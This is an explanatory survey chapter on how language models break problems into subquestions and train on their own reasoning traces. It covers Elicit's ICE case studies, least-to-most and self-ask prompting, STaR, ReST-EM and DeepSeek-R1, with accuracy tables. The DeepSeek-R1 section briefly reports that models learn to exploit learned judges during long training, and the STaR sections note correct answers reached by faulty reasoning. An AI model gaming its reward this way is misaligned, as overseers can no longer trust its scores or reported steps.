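Ought did measure accuracy when it used ICE to develop Elicit, its research assistant. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, described a five-step routine for improving a recipe:

1. The developer writes a minimal decomposition. To find out which placebo a medical trial used, the program might pick the most relevant part of the paper and then answer from it.
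2. The developer runs it on papers for which people have already written the correct answers.
3. The developer, or a model, scores the results.
4. The developer opens the traces of failed runs to find the step that went wrong. The program may have picked the wrong passage, or picked the right one and misread it.
5. The developer repairs that step by splitting it further, rewording the prompt or giving the model more context, and then returns to step 2.

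The researchers applied this routine to two tasks on randomised controlled trials, which assign participants to treatments by chance. One task was to determine whether a trial used a placebo and describe it. The other was to describe adherence, meaning how well participants in each treatment group kept to the treatment. They then tested the adherence recipe on QASPER, a dataset of questions about research papers on language processing.

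For comparison, the researchers used the method then running in Elicit, which was already a short decomposition. A small model ranked the paper's paragraphs by relevance, and a version of GPT-3 answered from the top-ranked one. All the results below come from test cases that the researchers held back during development.

| Task | Test cases | Elicit's method | Best recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
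| Describing the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Describing participant adherence | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answering QASPER questions | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The number of correct placebo descriptions rose from 5 to 13 out of 20. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the better recipe's accuracy runs from about 41 to 85 per cent. In 14 of the 15 earlier failures, the program had wrongly concluded that the trial had no placebo, so it never tried to describe one.

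The researchers wrote a recipe that mirrored their own reasoning about whether a trial had used a placebo. It identified the arms of the trial, described each one and checked whether any looked like a placebo. Separately, it asked what each paragraph implied and combined the answers. The traces showed that almost all the improvement came from the paragraph questions, not from the steps that most resembled a careful reader's reasoning. Whenever the program tentatively identified a placebo arm, it also found that participants might have been able to tell which arm they were in, so it returned "unclear". A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94 per cent on the same task, though it described only 10 per cent of the placebos correctly.

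The adherence scores are better compared with that of a program that always replies "not mentioned". Such a program could have scored up to 59 per cent, more than the 53 per cent for Elicit's method, because the papers gave information about adherence for only 56 of the 135 arms. The best recipe scored 70 per cent, which beats the program by much less than the 17-point difference in the table. Reppert and colleagues calculated that a difference as large as those 17 points would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.006), but added that the true p-value is somewhat higher because several arms often come from the same paper.

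Splitting the work further did not reliably help. Accuracy on adherence fell from 61 to 54 per cent when the model also reviewed all the selected paragraphs together and discarded those it did not need. A different step, which added missing context to each paragraph, also lowered accuracy to 54 per cent.

Two other changes produced the gains on adherence and QASPER. The first improved how the program selected paragraphs. For each paragraph, the program measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt", and it kept the paragraphs where that probability was low. This raised accuracy from 53 to 61 per cent on adherence and from 38 to 55 per cent on QASPER.

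The second change added worked examples to the prompt, each with a question, a supporting paragraph and an expert's answer. Accuracy then rose to 70 per cent on adherence and 69 per cent on QASPER. The examples showed how detailed an answer should be, for instance that it should include a supplement's average daily intake and not just a remark that compliance was good. Human demonstrations therefore still accounted for about half of the improvement on both tasks, although they were now in the prompt instead of a training set and showed how to answer a question rather than how to break it up.

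Since the researchers compared several variants on the same adherence test set, the best one's score may be slightly too high. The same variant also came first on QASPER, which they had not developed it for, so it is less likely that they picked it by luck. But the reason it worked may have been specific to the models of the time. Reppert and colleagues attributed most of the gains to better use of long texts, and their model could handle only 4,096 tokens (word fragments) at once, including its answer. This kind of help is less useful for models that can read a whole paper at once.

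### The supervision that remained

An appendix to *Iterated Decomposition* classifies the ways in which a process can vary and people can supervise it. Four of its questions show how much the developer still did:

| Question | Options | In the case studies |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs the decomposition? | The developer, the user, the model or a combination | Mostly the developer, with occasional choices by the model |
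| Who supervises the steps? | The developer, the model or the user | The developer |
| What is the supervision for? | Repairing the decomposition, correcting errors during a run, deciding whether to trust an answer, or producing feedback to train the model | Repairing the decomposition |
| Does the supervisor know the correct answer? | Yes or no | Yes, always |

The model took over one of the four human roles, producing the steps. People still designed the decomposition, judged the steps and supplied the correct answers. For the medical tasks, two paid workers each answered every question, and someone at Ought then wrote the final version, in most cases making substantial changes. Specialists in language processing had written the answers in QASPER.

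These results therefore show that a developer who knows the right answers can find and repair weak steps in a program she wrote. They are not evidence that a model can decompose problems well without supervision. The creatine recipe lets the model choose the subquestions, but its accuracy is unknown. The case studies measured accuracy, but they used mostly human-designed decompositions. They also did not involve the kind of problem that motivates scalable oversight, such as designing a transit system, where nobody can look up the correct answer.

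The appendix also distinguishes processes by causality, meaning whether the written reasoning actually led to the answer. Developers usually cannot verify this for a chain of thought. They can ensure it by passing the reasoning to a new call with no other information it could use to solve the task. The creatine recipe does not meet this condition. Its final call receives the original question along with the subanswers, so GPT-3 could ignore the subanswers and answer from memory.

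Reppert and colleagues expected that models would eventually create the decompositions, analyse the errors and revise the programs themselves. They hoped people could still, in principle, understand how a model had solved a task, even when machines did almost all the decomposition and supervision. They also expected that, without better tools, systems trained on outcomes would "eventually crush" process supervision on performance.

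### A log of a run is not a training set

Besides the decomposition trace, an ICE trace contains the exact prompts, the intermediate values and the program's source code. Developers use the trace for debugging. ICE does not train a model on it, and it can contain bad steps as easily as good ones.

To turn such logs into training data, a developer would have to extract each call's input and output, decide which to keep and fine-tune a model on them. The mode would determine what the model learned. A trace from human mode pairs what a person saw with what they did, as the 2018 plan required. In machine mode the replies come from a model, so training on them would teach one model to imitate another, or itself. Augmented mode falls in between, because a person may have written the reply or accepted the default.

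The case studies used traces only to improve the recipes. The researchers also fine-tuned small models to select paragraphs about adherence, which raised accuracy on that subtask from 72 to 94 per cent, but they trained them on paragraphs that weaker models had found and experts had checked. The best recipe did not use these fine-tuned models. Reppert and colleagues listed distillation as future work that could reduce the cost of running complex decompositions.

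### ICE and Ought after 2022

Ought did not take this programme much further under its own name. In September 2023, it announced that Elicit had become a separate public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social mission (Ought, 2023). The board, which included Paul Christiano, sold Ought's intellectual property to the new company, and most of the staff moved there. Ought kept a stake in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume work if Elicit made a profit for its investors.

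The last ICE release on piwheels' *ought-ice* page dates from February 2023. Ecosyste.ms' *Interactive Composition Explorer* page lists the last code update as April 2025 and still includes a warning that any part of ICE may change.

Elicit kept the commitment to visible steps. In a post on AI safety, it wrote that it favours systems made of bounded components over large black-box models. It wanted people to be able to understand the decompositions and supervise the steps directly. Elicit later added agents that can handle a wider range of research tasks than its systematic reviews do, and in August 2026 it launched a product called Research Agent.

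## How do least-to-most and self-ask prompting obtain decompositions from a few examples?

In its recipe for the creatine question, Ought described in words the subquestions it wanted GPT-3 to write. Other researchers in 2022 instead wrote prompts containing exemplars, which are worked examples of problems broken into subproblems. The model then continued the pattern on a new problem. Like Ought's recipes, this method doesn't require training a human predictor. Most of the prompts described below contain between one and about two dozen exemplars, whereas the predictor in the 2018 experiments needed thousands of expert queries.

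### Least-to-most prompting

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, set out to fix a weakness of chain-of-thought prompting, where each exemplar includes written reasoning before its answer. Models prompted in that way often failed on problems harder than the exemplars. Least-to-most prompting has two stages:

1. Decomposition. The prompt contains exemplars of problems split into subproblems, followed by the new problem. The model lists the subproblems.
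2. Solving. A program sends the subproblems to the model one at a time. Each prompt contains exemplars of solved subproblems, the subproblems solved so far with their answers, and the next one. The original problem comes last.

The most striking results came from SCAN, which tests whether a system can translate English commands into sequences of actions. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov et al., 2022) illustrates the method with the command "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model first lists the four shorter commands in the table, then translates each one with the earlier translations in the prompt.

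| Subproblem | Translation |
|---|---|
| look right | Turn right, look |
| look around right | The translation of "look right", 4 times |
| look around right thrice | The translation of "look around right", 3 times |
| walk twice | Walk, walk |
| The whole command | The third translation followed by the fourth, 26 actions in all |

SCAN's length split tests a system on longer action sequences than those in the training data. Zhou and colleagues gave the model 14 examples of translated commands for both chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting, and another 8 examples of decomposition for least-to-most prompting only. The table shows the percentage of commands that three OpenAI models translated correctly. They tested text-davinci-002 on a random sample of 100 commands.

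| Method | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and translations only | 0.4 | 6.0 | 16.7 |
| Chain of thought | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 |
| Least-to-most | 60.7 | 76.0 | 99.7 |

Specialised systems for SCAN had trained on more than 15,000 examples, far more than the 22 exemplars used here. But SCAN's commands come from a grammar of only 20 rules, and Zhou and colleagues chose the translation exemplars to cover everything a command can mean. The researchers had therefore already worked out how to decompose a command, much as Christiano and colleagues had when they wrote an algorithm to stand in for the human. The model's contribution was to apply the pattern reliably to longer commands.

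Least-to-most prompting helped less on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The prompt contained a single exemplar, which takes two steps to solve. With code-davinci-002, least-to-most prompting solved 62.4 per cent of the problems and chain-of-thought prompting 60.9 per cent. The advantage came from the longer problems. Compared with chain-of-thought, least-to-most prompting raised accuracy from 39.1 to 45.2 per cent on problems that take at least five steps, but lowered it from 76.7 to 74.5 per cent on those that take two.

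Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all of the problems it had failed if a person supplied the decomposition. This did not surprise them, since splitting a mathematics problem into parts you can solve essentially solves it. If that is right, writing the decomposition is the hardest part of the work, and in 2022 people still did it better than models did.

The exemplars also had to match the type of problem. A prompt that showed how to break up word problems did not help the model break up a question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", so someone had to write new exemplars for such questions. *Reason from Future* (2025) points out another limitation: the list of subproblems never changes once the model starts solving them. The list may be wrong or incomplete because the model writes it before it has any intermediate results. Ought's creatine recipe had the same limitation.

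### Self-ask and the compositionality gap

Self-ask prompting has the model answer each subquestion before it writes the next. Ofir Press and colleagues introduced it in 2022 in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, after finding that GPT-3 often stated two facts correctly but could not combine them. A model may correctly state that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that John Boyne was born in 1971, yet give the wrong year when asked for the birth year of the book's author. Researchers call that last question a two-hop question because it takes two facts to answer.

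The compositionality gap measures how often this happens:

gap = (questions with every subquestion right but the whole question wrong) ÷ (questions with every subquestion right)

Suppose a model answers both subquestions correctly for 50 questions, but answers the whole question correctly for only 30 of them. The gap is 20 ÷ 50, or 40 per cent. Reppert and colleagues report that Press and colleagues found a gap of about this size. The gap excludes questions where the model lacks one of the facts, so a larger model can know more facts and answer more questions correctly while its gap stays the same.

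Later researchers disagree somewhat about the effect of scale. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes the gap as persisting across model sizes and in recent frontier models. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found that it shrinks in larger models but does not close. In Meta's Llama 3 family, it fell from 72 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 39 per cent at 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion. These percentages are not directly comparable with the original 40 per cent, because Khandelwal and Pavlick used short input-output pairs instead of full questions, and their four tasks included arithmetic and translation.

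Self-ask tries to narrow the gap by having the model write down the missing step. The prompt contains a few questions worked through with fixed labels, and the model continues with the same labels. The question in this example, about a roller coaster, comes from a different set of exemplars, but it shows the format:

| Label | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured? |
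| Follow up | Which company manufactured Lost Gravity? |
| Intermediate answer | Mack Rides |
| Follow up | Which country is Mack Rides from? |
| Intermediate answer | Germany |
| Final answer | Germany |

People wrote this complete decomposition trace as an exemplar, but given a new question, the model writes every line after the question. According to Reppert and colleagues, Press and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting narrowed the gap and that follow-up questions narrowed it further.

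The labels also make it easy to add a search engine. A program can stop the model after it writes a follow-up question, search for that question and insert the result as the intermediate answer. Press and colleagues wrote a test set, Bamboogle, that suits this setup. *ARBOR* (2026) describes it as 125 handwritten two-hop questions that are hard for a search engine to answer directly, although Wikipedia contains the evidence for each part.

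When self-ask runs without a search engine, the model writes the whole trace as one continuous text, as in a chain of thought, so the steps are not isolated from one another the way Ought's workspaces are.

### Separate prompts for separate steps

Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, came closer to isolated workspaces. In their method, one prompt has exemplars only for breaking up the task, and each type of subtask has its own prompt with its own exemplars. To concatenate the first letters of the words in "Jack Ryan", the system works as follows:

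1. The decomposing model writes a subquestion, "What are the words in 'Jack Ryan'?", and names the prompt that should handle it.
2. A program sends the subquestion to that prompt, which returns "Jack" and "Ryan".
3. The program adds this answer to the decomposing model's text, and the model writes the next subquestion, about the first letter of each word.
4. A third prompt joins the letters, and the decomposing model then writes a marker to show that it has finished.

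The decomposing model receives the whole history, while a model handling a subtask receives only its own exemplars and its input text. A developer can replace any of these prompts with a search engine or an ordinary program, or let the decomposing prompt call itself. To reverse a long list, for instance, the system can split it in half repeatedly until each piece is short enough for the model to reverse reliably.

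The researchers tested whether separate prompts had any advantage over a longer chain of thought. They used a harder task, concatenating letters from other positions in each word, and wrote out the same steps as a single chain of thought. Separate prompts were more accurate, and their accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent on longer inputs while that of the chain of thought fell. The comparison does not isolate the effect of leaving the wider problem out of each prompt, because the separate prompts also had room for more exemplars of each subtask.

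Khot and colleagues also tested whether searching with subquestions helps. They used 300 test questions from each of three multi-hop datasets and annotated 20 further questions by hand to supply the exemplars. Searching with each subquestion beat answering from the model's memory in every case. It also beat searching with the original question, except with Codex, OpenAI's code model, on the HotpotQA dataset, where the two were about equal.

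Some improvements came mostly from better answer extraction rather than better reasoning. In two arithmetic tests, the researchers kept the chain of thought unchanged and added a second call to GPT-3 to extract the final answer. Accuracy rose from 36 to 50.6 per cent on GSM8K and from 78 to 95 per cent on the other test, because a simple text search for "answer is" had missed many correct answers.

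### Getting by with fewer human decompositions

All these prompts still depended on a person to break up some problems of the right type. Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, had already trained a model to write subquestions without any human decompositions. They collected about 10 million simple questions, most of them from web pages. For each hard question q, an algorithm then looked for the two simple questions s₁ and s₂ with the highest value of

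similarity(q, s₁) + similarity(q, s₂) − similarity(s₁, s₂)

The first two terms favour simple questions that resemble the hard one, and the last prevents the algorithm from choosing the same question twice in different words. The resulting pairs were too unreliable for the model to copy, so the researchers used a technique from machine translation. The model turned sets of simple questions into hard questions and learned to recover the original sets. It also turned hard questions into sets of simple ones and learned to recover the hard questions. It eventually learned to turn "What profession do H. L. Mencken and Albert Camus have in common?" into one question about each man. A second model answered these subquestions, and a third used the answers to resolve the original question.

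On HotpotQA, this raised the score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 77.0 to 80.1. An older system that relied on human decompositions and handwritten rules scored 79.8. On a version of the test with paragraphs designed to defeat shortcuts, the score rose from 65.2 to 76.2, while the older system scored 76.3.

The researchers then removed parts of the trace to find out which parts helped. The third model scored 80.2 when given the sentences containing the subanswers, without the subquestions. It scored 76.9 with the subquestions but no subanswers, which was no better than with neither. The subquestions helped by leading the second model to relevant sentences, which a fairly poor subquestion can also do. A higher final score is therefore weak evidence that the decompositions were good.

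Paranjape, Lundberg and colleagues (2023), in *ART*, kept human decompositions but reused them across tasks. They wrote programs (sequences of substeps, some of which call a search engine or run code) for a few examples of each of 15 tasks. For a new task, ART selects three related tasks from this library and puts two programs from each in the prompt. If about 50 examples with correct answers are available, it chooses them by trying each group of tasks and keeping the one that gives the highest accuracy. Otherwise, a language model judges which tasks are similar.

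On tasks outside the library, ART beat prompts that contained only questions and answers by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Turning off the search engine and the other tools lowered its average score on the test tasks by more than 12 points. The two averages may not cover exactly the same tasks, but they suggest that much of the benefit came from the tools rather than from decomposition alone. People could also correct the programs, for example by adding a step that rounds the answer and gives its unit. On the 12 tasks where they did so, ART beat the best published GPT-3 results by more than 20 points on average, which suggests that human judgment about the steps still helped a great deal.

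### Does learning from human text make the steps human?

A defender of these methods could argue that the steps are still human in the sense that matters. GPT-3 learned from text that people wrote, including textbooks and worked solutions, so its subquestions should resemble those a person would ask. One exemplar about apples is far too little to teach a model to break up problems in general, so most of that ability must come from pretraining, the initial training on a huge amount of text. On this view, pretraining had already produced the human predictor, using far more data than Ought could have recorded.

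The argument is right that much of the ability comes from the training text. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, a model trained on artificial biographies answered 97 per cent of questions about single facts but almost none that combined two. Adding examples of combined facts to the training text helped with new questions about the people in those examples, but not with questions about anyone else. The model answered without writing out steps, so the experiment shows only that a model's ability to combine facts can depend closely on its training text, not that its steps resemble a person's.

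Pretraining text is also a poor substitute for the records Ought wanted. People usually publish the finished explanation without the thinking that led to it, and some of what they publish is careless or wrong. A model that imitates this text well will sometimes imitate the mistakes. Developers also train models further after pretraining, and the more they reward results at that stage, the less we can infer about a model's steps from the origin of its pretraining text.

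Exemplars do not close this gap, because they often determine the form of a step more than its content. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that exemplars mainly helped strong models put their answers in the expected format. Prompts with no exemplars gave the highest accuracy in most of its tests. In the roller coaster example, "In which country does Lost Gravity stand?" would fit the self-ask format but would not help find the manufacturer. SCAN is an exception, since its exemplars contained nearly all the rules the model needed.

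The argument also doesn't address whether anyone endorsed the steps. The researchers approved the exemplars, but nobody approved the subquestions the model writes for a new problem. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of such methods, warns that models may omit a necessary subtask or add an irrelevant one. Pretraining makes human-looking steps more likely, which is useful, but someone still has to check whether each step is right.

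### Do newer models still benefit?

The early results come from models that rarely decomposed a problem unless prompted to. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, do much of this decomposition unprompted. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared two of them with ordinary models of the same generation. The compositionality gap was 31 per cent for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. It was 18 per cent for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o. The researchers could not tell what caused the larger drop between OpenAI's models, because OpenAI has not published how o4-mini works.

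In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a ready-made decomposition still helps. They gave nine models 1,433 questions from six datasets to answer from memory. Each model answered every question three ways: directly, with all the subquestions listed in one prompt, and with each subquestion in a separate call that left out the original question. A language model wrote or converted the decompositions, and the researchers checked every one by hand, so bad decompositions cannot explain the results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Bamboogle for the five largest models.

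| Model | Direct answer | Subquestions in one prompt | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.7 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.5 | 72.3 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.7 | 75.6 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 | 87.0 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.6 | 87.8 | 87.0 |

Decomposition helped the two open models greatly and made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. A three-point change on Bamboogle is only about four questions. The open models gained much less on some other datasets, such as HotpotQA, where Llama improved by less than five points. The version with all the subquestions in one prompt also included a few examples that the direct version lacked, which may explain part of its gains.

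Separate calls, the arrangement closest to Ought's isolated workspaces, lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on the other five datasets by between 3 and 8 points. One possible reason is that a subquestion about a person with a common name is harder to answer without the context of the original question. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have already learned the necessary reasoning, and that breaking the question up for them helps little and sometimes interferes.

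These results show that better accuracy on ordinary questions is no longer a strong reason to ask for explicit subquestions. However, the tests used factual questions with two or a few steps, and all of the models date from 2025 or earlier. The results do not rule out that decomposition helps with problems too large for one model to handle at once, which were the original reason for amplification.

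Madhwal and colleagues also used decompositions to detect errors. When a model's direct answer differed from the answer it reached through subquestions, the direct answer was more likely to be wrong, so they had the model reply "I don't know" in those cases. Checking for disagreement detected errors better than the standard methods they compared it with. The check cannot detect a false belief that leads to the same wrong answer both ways.

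### What people still did

The table shows how much human decomposition each method used and where the subquestions for a new problem came from.

| Method | What people supplied | Who wrote the new subquestions |
|---|---|---|
| Least-to-most prompting on SCAN | 8 exemplars of decomposition and 14 of translation | The prompted model |
| Self-ask | A few questions worked through with labels | The prompted model |
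| Decomposed prompting with search | 20 annotated questions, 15 of them in each prompt | The prompted model |
| Unsupervised question decomposition | No decompositions, but correct answers to train the answering models | A model trained on automatically matched questions |
| ART | Programs for a few examples of each of 15 tasks | The prompted model |

People still designed the format and decided what information each model call received. They also supplied the correct answers used to score the methods, and those answers could influence the steps even though no model was trained on its own traces. For example, ART chooses the exemplars that give the highest accuracy, so it selects a style of decomposition by how often it leads to correct answers.

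Newer methods need even less from people. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prompts its decomposing model with only an instruction to break the question into subquestions, with no exemplars. A model can also judge the steps, which people seldom did in any of these methods. *RISE* (2025) bases its exemplars on self-ask and uses GPT-4o to score the resulting decompositions for conciseness, relevance, order and focus on the original question.

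## How does a model train on its own successful traces?

Exemplars lead a model to write decompositions, but they don't change its weights, so every prompt has to include them. In self-training, developers fine-tune a model on its own outputs that pass a filter. Developers commonly use an outcome filter, which keeps a trace only if its final answer is correct. With this filter, about ten exemplars and a list of questions with known answers can yield thousands of training traces that nobody has to write or read.

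### The STaR loop

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, set out a simple version of this method, whose name is short for Self-Taught Reasoner. They wanted a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Paying people to write out the reasoning for a whole training set was expensive. Putting a few exemplars in a prompt was cheap, but it usually gave lower accuracy than fine-tuning a model on a large set of bare answers. STaR combines the two resources in a loop:

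1. The researchers write a few exemplars, each with a question, some reasoning and an answer.
2. The model, prompted with the exemplars, writes reasoning and an answer for every question in a large dataset.
3. A program compares each answer with the correct one and discards the traces that got it wrong.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the traces that remain.
5. The fine-tuned model goes back to step 2 and writes a new set of traces. The loop stops when accuracy no longer improves.

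Fine-tuning starts from the original model in every round, which helps prevent overfitting. Each round therefore benefits from the previous one only through the traces, which a better model than before generates.

A STaR trace is one short passage of reasoning, not a tree of subquestions. In one exemplar, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the reasoning is that the answer should be a place for groceries before the checkout and that a grocery cart makes the most sense. Nobody checks the steps in the traces the model generates. Zelikman and colleagues assumed that traces with correct answers are better than those with wrong ones, although a trace can reach a correct answer through faulty steps.

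### Filtering as reinforcement learning

Discarding the failures looks like ordinary data cleaning, but it approximates a standard method of reinforcement learning called the policy gradient. Let x be a question, y its correct answer and t a trace the model might write, including its final answer. Let p(t | x) be the probability that the model writes t, and let R be 1 if the trace ends in y and 0 otherwise. The aim is to maximise the expected number of correct answers:

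J = Σ E[R], summed over all questions, with t drawn from p(t | x)

For each question, the expectation is a sum of p(t | x) × R over all possible traces. Training changes only p, and the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p. This gives

∇J = Σ E[R × ∇log p(t | x)]

To estimate this, a program can sample traces from the model and add up the terms. If it samples ten traces and four are correct, the six wrong ones have R = 0 and add nothing to the sum. Each of the other four contributes ∇log p(t | x), the same gradient that ordinary fine-tuning uses to make a text more likely. Filtering out the wrong traces and fine-tuning on the rest therefore pushes the model toward more correct answers.

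The match is exact only when the traces are random samples from the model being updated. STaR instead uses only the model's most likely trace for each problem, which reduces noise but explores fewer ways of solving the problem. It also trains for many steps on the same batch, so after the first step the traces come from an earlier version of the model.

The formula also shows that a question the model gets wrong has no effect on training. This is a weakness because the loop stops improving the model once the model stops solving new questions.

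### Showing the model the answer

Zelikman and colleagues tried to get around this with a technique they called rationalization. When the model fails a question, the researchers mark the correct answer in the prompt and ask for reasoning that leads to it. They then remove the mark and train the model on the trace as if it had found the answer unaided. The policy-gradient argument fits these traces less well, because the model had seen the answer when it wrote them.

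Rationalization made the largest difference in arithmetic, where the model had to add two numbers digit by digit. After one round, accuracy on two-digit numbers rose from less than 1 per cent to 32 per cent. Without rationalization, the model generally had to master numbers of one length before it made progress on the next, much as the agent in the 2018 permutation task had to learn short chains before long ones. After 16 rounds with rationalization, overall accuracy was 89.5 per cent, compared with 76.3 per cent for a model trained on 10,000 sums without worked steps.

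### STaR's results and its human raters

The main tests used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA has everyday questions with five options each, and GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems that Zhou and colleagues used to test least-to-most prompting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars with answers only | 20.9 | 3.0 |
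| Exemplars with reasoning | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on all the correct answers, without reasoning | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR came close to the 73.0 per cent scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. On GSM8K it still failed about nine problems in ten, and rationalization raised the number solved by only about eight out of 1,319. The model also had much less to learn from on GSM8K, where the final training set covered only 28.7 per cent of the training questions, compared with 86.7 per cent for CommonsenseQA.

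The CommonsenseQA scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers reported the best result on the development set. The human exemplars also mattered more than one might expect from so few. When the researchers left them out of the fine-tuning text, STaR without rationalization scored 60.9 per cent, hardly better than training on the answers alone. Keeping the exemplars in the prompt while the model wrote new traces also stopped its reasoning from drifting away from their style over successive rounds.

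Zelikman and colleagues also asked twenty crowdworkers to compare explanations for 50 CommonsenseQA questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both with exemplars alone and after STaR. Each worker saw ten questions and ranked three explanations for each by how well they justified the answer. Two were from GPT-J, one with exemplars alone and one after STaR, and a person had written the third for an earlier dataset. The workers were 30 per cent more likely to rank STaR's explanation above the one from exemplars alone (p = 0.039) and 74 per cent more likely to prefer it to the human one (p < 0.001).

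The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the human explanations were careless. One justified "shake hands" with the words "A handshake is a globally widespread." Zelikman and colleagues thought the result showed how difficult it is to get good explanations from people. They did not claim that the model explained things as well as a person can. Any large recording programme, including the one planned in 2018, would have had the same difficulty getting good explanations.

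In GSM8K, where people had written full solutions, the model used the same number of calculation steps as the human solution a little more than half the time. Otherwise, it usually took fewer. Sometimes it skipped steps, but it also found real shortcuts. It solved one seven-step problem in a single step by ignoring redundant information.

Raising a model's accuracy can worsen its calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its chance of being right. *EpiCaR* (2026), which proposes a rival training method, describes STaR as putting accuracy first and often making calibration considerably worse.

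### Human solutions against model solutions

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran a similar loop, called ReST-EM, at Google DeepMind with PaLM 2 models. They used 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 programming problems from APPS. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 programs for each programming problem. A solution passed if its final answer was correct, and a program passed if it met all the test cases. The researchers kept at most ten passing solutions or programs per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate the training set, and fine-tuned the original model on them.

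The letters EM stand for expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between two steps. The first step defines a target distribution over solutions,

q(t | x) ∝ R × p(t | x)

which is the model's own distribution with the wrong solutions removed. The second step fine-tunes the original model towards q. Correct solutions become more likely, but a problem that the model fails in all 32 attempts contributes nothing to that round.

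Singh and colleagues did not use rationalization to reach such problems, because in early trials it produced many more solutions with a correct answer and incorrect reasoning. Instead, they made the model's choice of words more random by raising a setting called temperature to 0.7. By contrast, Zelikman and colleagues had found that at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, their model more often reached correct answers by bad reasoning, and training on those traces made it worse. Their model, GPT-J, was far weaker than the PaLM 2 models Singh and colleagues used, so the better way to collect extra traces may depend on how well the model can already reason.

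ReST-EM raised accuracy on MATH by about 6 percentage points for both the large and the small PaLM 2 model. Additional rounds helped a little on mathematics. The large model reached 41 per cent after two rounds and 41.9 per cent after three, compared with 40.3 per cent after a single round with three times as many solutions. On programming, a second round lowered accuracy on new problems, although accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting to the small training set.

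The researchers also compared human and model traces as training data. ReST-EM beat fine-tuning on the datasets' human-written solutions by a wide margin, but it used several solutions per problem, while the human data usually had one. For a fairer test, the researchers selected the roughly 5,000 MATH problems for which the model had found at least one correct solution. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on one human solution per problem and another on one correct model solution per problem, chosen at random. The copy trained on model solutions did better.

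This is the strongest evidence in these studies that model-written steps can replace human ones as training data, but the selection left out about a third of the problems. The model could not solve these, and they were where human solutions would have added most. The test also measured final answers, so it does not show that the model's steps were better reasoning. Singh and colleagues suggested that a model learns more easily from solutions that resemble what it would write itself. If they are right, the human solutions may have been equally good but harder to imitate.

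### DeepSeek-R1 and human demonstrations

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to remove all human reasoning from this stage of training. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1*, published in *Nature* in September 2025, argues that human demonstrations are hard to produce in large numbers and pass on people's cognitive biases. DeepSeek also hypothesized that a model trained to copy human demonstrations cannot explore better methods that people do not use, and it trained a model called R1-Zero to test this.

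R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had been pretrained but not yet trained on examples of following instructions. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program gave one reward for a correct answer and another for using the tags properly. DeepSeek did not train a model to judge the answers or the steps in these reasoning tasks, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training.

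For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts, and the training method compared them with one another. It gave each attempt an advantage A, calculated from that attempt's reward r and the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the rewards for correctness have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Counting only these rewards, each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, whereas STaR does not train on its failures. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, the rewards are equal and provide no training signal, so this method also needs questions the model can sometimes solve.

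R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, and reached 86.7 per cent when a program took the most common of several answers. Its reasoning grew much longer, and the model began to recheck earlier steps and try alternative approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of this. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in these passages.

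The traces were hard to read, however. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same passage, and nothing in its reward discouraged this. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, in four stages:

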